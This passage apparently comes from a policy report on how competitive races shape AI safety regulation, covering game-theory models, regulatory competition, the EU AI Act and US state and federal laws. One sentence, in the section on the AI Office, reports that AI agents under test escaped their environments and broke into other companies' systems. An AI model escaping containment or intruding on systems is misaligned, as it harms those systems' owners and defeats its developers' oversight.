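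Another of their examples has one producer and three specialists, and the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Its costs and revenues differ, so its scores can't be compared with those above. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three domains and lowers total safety. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the producer prevents this. With both minimums, the least safe of the three products is safer than it was without regulation, and performance doesn't fall.

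Minimums on both companies can even raise their profits. In the simple case, if the law requires 0.5 from the producer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. The companies couldn't have reached this result through an informal agreement. Once the producer had delivered 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. It would then earn 0.31 and leave the producer with 0.13, less than the producer earns with no deal. A producer that foresees this won't invest in the first place. The law is a commitment device, meaning it makes each company's promise believable to the other.

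Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies openly call for regulation. Rivals could have a similar motive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms above a critical market size race towards AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Such firms should welcome a rule that slowed them all.

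The backfiring result may not carry over directly to a race, because Laufer and colleagues' model has only one producer. Where several compete, a specialist could take its business to one that does more of the safety work, which would weaken the effect. But competitive pressure would strengthen it. In their simulations with two attributes, a producer that faced no minimum of its own put everything into performance and left safety to the specialist, and a frontier developer with a rival close behind has even more reason to do so. The result is a warning mainly for laws that regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. Between direct rivals, a weak rule can still do some good, as the minimum of 0.5 on both developers showed.

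### Punishing recklessness or rewarding care

A minimum can also be too strict. The two-developer example can't show this because performance there only decides who wins, so a higher minimum for both always looks better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives speed a value of its own.

In this model, developers meet in pairs and race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them, moves v times as fast, and takes the whole prize against a safe rival. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so the more profitable behaviour spreads.

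Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better than a safe pair unless the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is 33% when v = 1.5. Safe behaviour spreads without help only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, which is three times the total for a safe developer, who gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

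Han and colleagues then let safe developers respond to their rivals' behaviour. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the safe developer itself.

| Risk of disaster (v = 1.5) | Best for developers as a group | What spreads without incentives | Punishing unsafe developers | Rewarding safe developers |
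|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can suppress useful risk-taking | Leaves useful risk-taking alone |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Reduces unsafe behaviour, even when it costs the punisher as much speed as the target | Helps if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Not needed | Not needed |

In the middle band, punishment generally works at least as well as reward. Reward does better only when it is large and speeds up the recipient by much more than it slows the giver. In the lowest band, however, effective punishment leaves developers worse off. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers expect to earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as two safe ones, so a sanction that made both safe would cut their expected earnings by a sixth. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong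 sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

The model's idea of overshooting depends on who suffers, and it assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If outsiders also lost nine times as much as the developer, the point where recklessness stops being worthwhile would fall from 33% to about 3%. A regulator worried about catastrophes would then seldom be in the range where sanctions do harm.

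Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies. The parallel is loose because a government that fines a company doesn't slow itself down in a race. Jensen and colleagues also point out that Han and colleagues' approach leaves out competition between countries. A state that fears falling behind may choose weaker sanctions than its own developers' behaviour calls for.

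Another way to avoid overshooting is to penalise unsafe behaviour only where there is a voluntary commitment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises later work with the same model, compares this approach with penalising all unsafe behaviour. Penalties tied to commitments greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle band without affecting useful risk-taking in the lowest band.

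### Why a tax is harder to get right

Economists usually prefer to address harm to others with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the damage it does and lets it decide how careful to be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in a preprint, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that such a tax fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot tell by how much.

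Suppose a product would earn 10 and would do 100 of harm if it went wrong. The regulator puts the chance of this at 12% and the developer puts it at 6%. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 12, so the product shouldn't go on sale. If the developer only has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to pay 6 and releases the product. Double damages would raise that to 12 and stop the release. But they would also stop a product with the same earnings and potential harm that both sides agree has a 6% risk, even though its expected harm of 6 is less than the 10 it would earn.

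Guerreiro and colleagues prove that charging a developer for the full harm it causes would be enough if the developer and the regulator agreed on the odds of harm. Disagreement is much more realistic. They note that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, differ widely on how dangerous AI is.

The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. That would work if the regulator knew what the developer believed. If it has to ask, every developer will claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

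A flat tax per user can still act as a ban, since the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a product it thinks harmful. The tax works less well at the testing stage. Beta tests reveal how risky a product is, but they also expose people to it, so there is a best number of testers. At any tax rate, optimistic developers test on more people than pessimistic ones do, so no single rate can lead all of them to the best number.

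Guerreiro and colleagues propose a procedure with two stages:

1. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of people who may use the product during a beta test. Otherwise it allows full release.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal.

The cap works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears little of the harm itself, so each wants to test on more people than the regulator thinks wise and tests on exactly as many as the cap allows. A safety minimum has the same advantage, because a developer that would otherwise spend less will spend exactly the minimum, whether it is greedy, optimistic or frightened of a rival. Unlike taxes collected after the harm, the two-stage procedure also works when a company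 is too small to pay for the damage it causes.

This kind of trial has precedents. In 2015, Britain introduced the first financial "sandbox", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted sandboxes. Some AI developers also limit their own releases. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

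The model by Guerreiro and colleagues has a single developer in a single country, so it contains no race. If it had a foreign rival, a capped developer would sell to a few thousand testers while its competitor sold to everyone, and the cap could leak just as a home-only minimum does. The cap might also be too loose from the start. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the risk, and a government afraid of losing the race has a motive to keep that estimate low.

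## When rival jurisdictions pull rules down and when strict rules spread

A government that sets a strict safety minimum may lose the developer it wants to regulate. In the earlier example, a home developer facing a rival moving at full speed gained almost nothing by moving abroad to escape a minimum of 0.7, but a good deal by escaping one of 0.9. A government that foresees this may settle for the weaker minimum, or for none. Economists use the term regulatory competition when governments change their rules to attract or keep firms, or to avoid falling behind another state. A rival's speed-up can then lead to a weaker law as well as less careful behaviour by the developer under it.

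Strict rules can also spread, sometimes to countries that never passed them into law. Much of the argument over the EU's AI Act is about whether to expect strict rules to spread or rival jurisdictions to pull them down.

### How a race to the bottom works

American company law is the classic case of rival jurisdictions pulling rules down. Around 1890, New Jersey began to offer companies permissive charters and low fees, and Delaware copied it. When Woodrow Wilson, as governor, tightened New Jersey's law in 1913, companies registered in Delaware instead, and company fees still fund a sizeable part of Delaware's budget. Moving required little more than paperwork, because the companies' factories and customers could stay where they were.

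A race of this kind has four steps:

1. Firms can move, or move part of their business, for less than the rule costs them.
2. They threaten to leave for a jurisdiction with a laxer rule, and the government believes them.
3. The government values what the firms bring more than it values the rule, so it relaxes the rule.
4. The other jurisdiction loses its advantage and relaxes its own rule further.

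Suppose a rule is worth 10 to a government, and a firm brings the government 40 in taxes and jobs. The rule is worth keeping if the chance of it driving the firm away is below 25%. If a neighbour then repeals the same rule and that chance rises to 40%, the expected loss is 16, so the government repeals its rule too. The firm stays where it was, and both governments have given up something they valued. A firm can produce the same result by bluffing if governments can't tell how much moving would cost it.

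An AI company's staff, data centres and customers differ in how easily they can move to another country. A researcher with a visa can take a job abroad within months, and Fortune (2025) reported fears that European AI talent would migrate to more permissive places. A data centre usually takes more than a year to build and can't move afterwards, so a developer can only threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Electricity and chips probably matter more to that choice than safety law does. Customers rarely move, so a developer that wants to sell to a bank in Frankfurt has to obey the law that governs sales there.

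Whether the first step holds therefore depends on what the rule covers. A developer can avoid a law on training by training in another country. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever they made the product, so a company can avoid it only by giving up those sales. Companies sometimes do. *AI regulation* by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, the fullest treatment of regulatory competition over AI, notes that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

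The third step holds more firmly for AI than for most industries, because governments see frontier developers as a source of military power as well as jobs. Lancieri and colleagues read an American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's safety measures, as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. They also argue that companies can get weaker rules without moving, through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. They say the French developer Mistral partly captured EU rule-making on AI, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of EU data protection law. The Irish regulator did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after its European counterparts instructed it to impose a fine.

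### How strict rules spread

American federal law allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states. Carmakers did not want to lose so large a market, and once they could build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Congress later raised the national standard towards California's and let other states adopt California's limits. David Vogel named this upward pull the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). He also found it in Europe, where German carmakers, who already fitted cleaner engines for American buyers, supported stricter limits, while French and Italian carmakers opposed them.

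In Vogel's account, strict rules spread only if a large, rich market has voters who want them. Some producers must also gain from the rules, as the German carmakers did, so that environmental campaigners have allies in industry. The effect is much stronger for rules about a product than for rules about how a company makes it, because trade agreements make it easier for a country to block imports of a polluting car than of a clean car made in a polluting factory.

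Anu Bradford described a version that depends less on politics. In an article of 2012 and a book of 2020, both called *The Brussels Effect*, she argued that companies often apply EU rules worldwide without any other government asking them to. Having paid to comply, they may then lobby for the same rule at home, so that their domestic competitors have to pay as well. She sets five conditions:

- **Market size.** Leaving the market would cost companies more than obeying its rules.
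- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rules.
- **Strict rules.** The market's rules are tougher than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rules attach to something that can't easily move, such as consumers.
- **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one version for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

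An example, not Bradford's own, shows how the last condition interacts with a race. A developer would earn 10 in Europe before paying compliance costs of 2. Keeping a separate European version or launch schedule would cost another 3, while applying the European rule everywhere would cost another 1 in its other markets. The developer therefore applies the rule everywhere and keeps 7 instead of 5.

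If a rival speeds up and the rule requires extra weeks of testing, the developer loses more money from the delay in every market where the rival might get ahead. The cost of applying the rule elsewhere therefore rises from 1 to 6, and the developer does better to keep Europe separate and earn 5. If the cost of complying in Europe also rose to 8, both choices would lose money, and the developer would withhold the product. Competitive pressure therefore weakens the Brussels effect for rules that cause delay, but a rule that requires only a document can spread even in a close race.

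In *The Icarus Effect in EU Law*, Purnhagen and Wesseler (2026) describe the danger of regulating too strictly. If compliance is expensive and other markets are attractive enough, companies leave the EU or redirect their trade, and the EU loses some of the market power that made its rules spread.

### When large markets disagree

Bradford's conditions leave out how other large markets respond. Those markets are central to Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argues that the governments of the largest markets, which he took to be the United States and the EU, decide what global rules look like. Few companies can afford to leave either market, so neither government has much to fear from threats to leave. Both governments care far more about the cost of switching to another standard.

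Suppose two large markets would each gain 3 from a common standard, because companies could sell one product in both, but one market would have to switch to the other's standard. If switching costs 2, either market would still come out 1 ahead by switching, though each would rather the other did it. If it costs 5, neither will switch without compensation, but a deal is possible, because the side that keeps its standard gains 3 and needs to pay only a little over 2. If it costs 7, no deal can work, because the two together gain only 6. Each market then keeps its own standard and tries to recruit smaller countries to it.

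Drezner calls the last result rival standards, and his main example is genetically modified food, where American and European rules never converged. When the large markets agree but smaller states object, the large ones write club standards in a body they control, as they did for money laundering. If the smaller states agree too, they all adopt a harmonised standard. If nobody agrees, governments may sign sham standards they don't intend to enforce.

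For AI, the theory predicts that safety rules will converge where they are easy to adopt and diverge where a government thinks they would make it lose the lead. China is now a third large market, which makes a single standard less likely. In a race, the burden of adopting a standard depends on how close the rival is, though the theory treats that burden as more or less fixed. A standard that was easy to share one year could therefore become too burdensome the next.

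### What happened to labour and pollution rules

A race to the bottom starts with firms moving when rules tighten. Greenstone (2002) tested this in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, using 1.75 million observations of American factories. The Clean Air Act put polluting factories under stricter rules in counties whose air failed federal standards. He compared the growth of these factories with that of similar factories in cleaner counties. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output from polluting industries, relative to the cleaner counties.

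Those numbers overstate the national loss, since some of the work went to the cleaner counties. Moving to another county is also much easier than moving abroad, but some production did go abroad. Hanna (2010) found in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* that the same law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Strict rules do push some business elsewhere, but they don't drive all of it out.

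It is harder to show that governments respond by cutting their standards. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) used data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 to estimate how each country's protection of workers' rights changed when standards changed elsewhere, correcting statistically for countries' influence on each other. When other countries cut their standards, a country tended to cut its own. The link was stronger for labor practices than for labor laws, and strongest among countries that already had weak standards.

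A link of this kind shows only that governments move together, whether up or down. Konisky (2007) examined the direction in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, which covers how American states enforced federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. States responded to the enforcement efforts of the states they competed with for investment, whether their own effort was above or below their competitors'. In a pure race to the bottom, only states whose effort was above their competitors' would have responded.

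Trade can raise standards. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Those that exported mainly to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, as the California effect predicts. Again, the effect on how countries treated their workers in practice was weaker.

Together, the two labour studies suggest that a strict foreign customer improves the text of a law, while competition for investment weakens its enforcement. The same could easily happen with AI. A country might copy the EU's statute to satisfy its exporters and then fund an office too small to enforce it, which a comparison of statutes would miss. The analogy is imperfect, because an AI developer probably has more influence over its regulator than a typical factory had. Hundreds of thousands of factories can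 relocate one by one, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each matters enough to negotiate with a government directly.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act is the best test so far of whether strict AI rules spread. As a market-access rule, it covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, the duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027. In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses.

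Some of the Act's duties apply to nearly every general-purpose model, while others apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The table's last column is an inference about Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility.

| Duty | Models covered | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
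|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All, except some open-weight models | Yes, but the same documents can serve everyone cheaply |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | Only with difficulty, because a developer usually trains one model for every market |
| A public summary of the training content | All | No, because anyone can read it |
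| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, including tests by outside experts | Systemic risk | Not the results, which concern the same model everywhere, but it can launch elsewhere before the tests finish |
| Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | Partly, for example by reporting only what affects Europe |

Safety testing spreads worldwide only if the developer launches everywhere at once. A developer that fears losing the lead can release a model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later.

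Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases publicly, so developers may not be able to avoid it by keeping a model off the market either. If regulators and courts agree, the Act would cover the internal systems that a lab uses to build its next model, which a law tied strictly to sales would not.

The European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, began by sending two sets of formal requests for information in late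 August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had published no summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks.

TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She also said that competition had become so tough that companies might release products without enough testing. So she regards the Act as a way to absorb competitive pressure, even if it also has many other purposes.

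It is less clear whether the AI Office can do the job. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Bradford's second condition, regulatory capacity, requires more than this, because a regulator that learns of some incidents from the press can't easily tell whether a developer has cut its testing.

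### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code can prove compliance by following it, which saves it paperwork, while one that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

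Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to do so. In September 2026 the Commission's list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in a statement published by Euronews (2025) that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, the one on safety. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories.

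xAI's choice fits Drezner's theory. Most frontier developers already published safety policies of some kind, so signing the safety chapter required little new work. Disclosing training data is riskier when copyright holders are suing over it. One company's choice is weak evidence, but the CSIS comparison shows a similar pattern among governments, whose laws on frontier AI increasingly agree in outline but differ in definitions and scope. If the rules that spread are easy to meet, a widely shared safety standard may be one that most developers would have met anyway. It would still be useful in a race, because it would limit how far developers could cut their testing under pressure.

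Chinese developers are the main gap in coverage. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that the Commission had sent questions to Chinese companies too, so the EU claims authority over them. But the EU's strongest sanction is to restrict access to the European market, which is much less effective against an open-weight model. Once a company in Lyon has downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3, it can run the model on its own machines even if the EU shuts Moonshot out of the market.

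### Do developers apply EU rules everywhere?

The clearest published evidence of compliance is the summary of training content. In the week that enforcement began, AIAL, an Irish research group that studies AI accountability, searched for these summaries, found 39 and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The ones it graded mostly got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it collected data from, although the official template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, an omission that may be legal if one model derives from the other. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL could find a summary.

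Readers outside Europe can also open these summaries, so the Act has had some effect there, but the effect is weak if the summaries contain so little information. AIAL's grades are based on its own reading of the law, and a court might accept less.

Developers' privacy policies offer another test of whether strict rules spread. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers around the world still use the vocabulary of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law adopted in 2016. The AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a European company, mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This suggests that the Act has yet to match the GDPR's influence, but privacy policies would not normally cover safety-testing duties, and the Commission could not enforce those duties at the time.

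The EU's own hesitation may also limit how far its rules spread. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, argued that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. A company has less reason to redesign its products worldwide if the rule might be gone by the time it finishes.

### Products that reach Europe late

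If EU rules cost too much to follow, developers would be expected to release products late in Europe or not at all. Google launched AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that Google extended them to more than 100 countries while European users still got a list of links. In September 2026 Apple released a new AI version of Siri that was available in Britain but not on iPhones in the EU or anywhere in China. Apple has not fully explained why. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* blamed a dispute over how closed Apple's systems are.

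Well-known cases like these don't show how common delays are. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, counted delays across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States.

| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
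| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |

The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus. Developers could build on the model from the first day, but ordinary users in the EU had to wait for the app. A leading model now stays ahead of its rivals for about seven weeks, so a similar delay today would probably outlast its lead.

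GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found across the two markets to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. Images, audio and live video faced more obstacles than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the power to enforce them had not yet taken effect when the data ended.

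Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, yet the EU had more delays than Britain. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law meant for language models. Much of the delay may therefore come from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce without lowering any standard. The rate of delays fell over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market.

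Attributing the delays to regulation calls for some caution, because GovAI worked from public sources and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame EU rules. CEPA notes that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Outsiders can't tell which is true. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, takes the regulatory cause seriously enough to urge policymakers to weigh delays when they design rules.

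Delaying a launch in Europe does little to slow a race. The developer still launches in the United States on the same date, and its rivals still respond. European users have to wait, so the rule passes the competitive pressure on to them. Simultaneous launches are more promising, because a developer that wants to sell in Europe on the first day has to finish any required tests before it sells anywhere. The run of launches without European delays in early 2026 could mean that EU duties were already shaping worldwide releases, or equally that developers did not yet take those duties seriously, three months before anyone could be fined.

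### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues describe the choice a government faces when companies evade its rules. It can tolerate the evasion, which invites regulatory arbitrage, where companies pick whichever country's rules suit them. Or it can extend its law to conduct abroad and close the gaps, which risks fragmentation, where companies have to build separate products for each territory or abandon some territories. Reducing either problem usually worsens the other.

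| Outcome | What governments do | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Regulate at home and put up with some evasion | Arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Slow, and hard where security is involved | Review of international mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market sets a strict rule, and companies adopt it everywhere | Depends on companies' willingness and on other states not resisting | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
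| Full fragmentation | Each insists on its own rules at any cost | Duplicate products and slower spread of new technology | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which states insist on their own rules for what matters most to them, such as data centres and training data, and cooperate where they benefit. Allied countries might form clubs with common rules. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too entangled with geopolitical competition.

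Part of their case has weakened since they made it in 2025. They pointed to Meta and Apple, which had delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe. According to GovAI's figures, most such delays stemmed from data protection law, and they had disappeared for Meta and three other developers by early 2026. The problem persists for products built into a phone, such as Apple's new Siri. The political part of their case looks stronger, since the American government has attacked even a voluntary European code.

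Frontier AI is also more expensive to vary by country than most digital services. A social network can moderate posts differently in each country, but few companies could afford to train a separate frontier model for Europe. They can more cheaply vary launch dates, features and the amount of documentation. A government's safety rules are therefore most likely to hold beyond its borders if developers must meet them before the first release anywhere. Those rules also take the most time to meet, so a developer with a close rival has the strongest reason to fight them.

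## How the race argument has changed AI law in the United States, the European Union and China

Opponents of a safety rule often argue that it will let another country take the lead in AI. If lawmakers believe them, competitive pressure can weaken the rule before anyone has to follow it. One way to check for this effect is to compare a law's text before and after it changed, read the reasons lawmakers gave, and consider what else could explain the change. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, because a politician who already wanted less regulation may cite China because the argument is persuasive.

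By this test, the race with China has clearly shaped White House policy since January 2025. Its influence on American state laws, on the EU's AI Act and on China's own rules is harder to prove.

### Three states write frontier laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went further than the EU's AI Act. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing power. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and on the companies that supplied the computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

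In his veto message, Newsom objected that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and AI companies had strongly opposed the bill. None of this shows that he feared losing a race to China, because most of the leading American developers are based in his state and he had reason to listen to them even without a foreign rival.

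A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and duties on computing suppliers. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025, but removed it before the final text.

New York's RAISE Act lost even more before it became law. An early version required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers, and covered cheap models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 has none of these provisions and takes effect in January 2027. The table draws on CSIS's comparison, except for the Illinois date, which comes from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for businesses.

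| Bill | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protection | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Required | Yes | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE, early version | Required | Yes | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE, as signed | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
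| Illinois SB 315, approved in 2026 | Required every year from 2028 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

CSIS links the loss of outside evaluations to industry opposition, and observes that the bills that became law resemble what developers already do. New York legislators may also have wanted to match California, whose revenue threshold they adopted. Competitive pressure could have motivated the companies' objections, but the drafting history shows only that they objected and that legislators gave way.

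The requirement for outside evaluation would probably have absorbed more competitive pressure than any other provision in these bills. A developer that evaluates its own models can quietly shorten the tests when a rival announces a launch, but an independent evaluator is harder to rush. Illinois kept the requirement, so the race has not steadily weakened state law.

The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to developers that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A well-funded newcomer with little revenue could therefore race at the frontier without being subject to them. Epoch AI estimates that only three models, all from xAI or OpenAI, had passed the computing threshold by May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. The EU's threshold is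 one-tenth as high and covers about fifteen more models by the same estimates.

### Washington tries to overrule the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Abiri (2025) records in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters of the measure warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz had just held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and had attacked "European-style regulations" when he announced it.

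The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A second attempt to pass a ban, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. Abiri finds the race argument in the speeches of both parties, so many of the 99 probably agreed that America must stay ahead but not that state laws stood in the way.

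President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the new litigation task force. It also directed the department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws.

Here the administration does cite competition in its own documents. The stated aim of Trump's first AI order, in January 2025, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan, published that July as *Winning the Race*, recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and the December order built on that recommendation.

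Some companies had also asked for federal action. In submissions on the plan in March 2025, OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. But a single set of rules would save money for a company that sells in fifty states, regardless of competition with China, so the race is unlikely to be these companies' only motive.

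The order has had little effect on the law so far. The National Law Review found that, by May 2026, the Commerce Department had not finished its review of state laws and related work at two other agencies had stalled. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must comply with state laws until a court or Congress displaces them. The threat to state laws may have made some legislators more cautious. Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, though the industry had already been pressing New York's lawmakers for months.

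### A plan for clearance becomes voluntary

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then began to consider reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines and said models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

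The order that Trump issued at the start of June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The title puts innovation first, but that does little to show that the mandatory part was removed out of fear of China. Developers' objections could explain the change just as well, as could doubts about whether the government had enough experts to test every model on time.

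A voluntary review is least effective when competitive pressure is greatest. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by letting officials test its model, but one whose rival is about to launch can skip the tests. The US government has some informal influence as a large customer. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so a company that withdrew would attract attention.

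Within two weeks the administration did impose a binding rule, but it limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models and required no tests.

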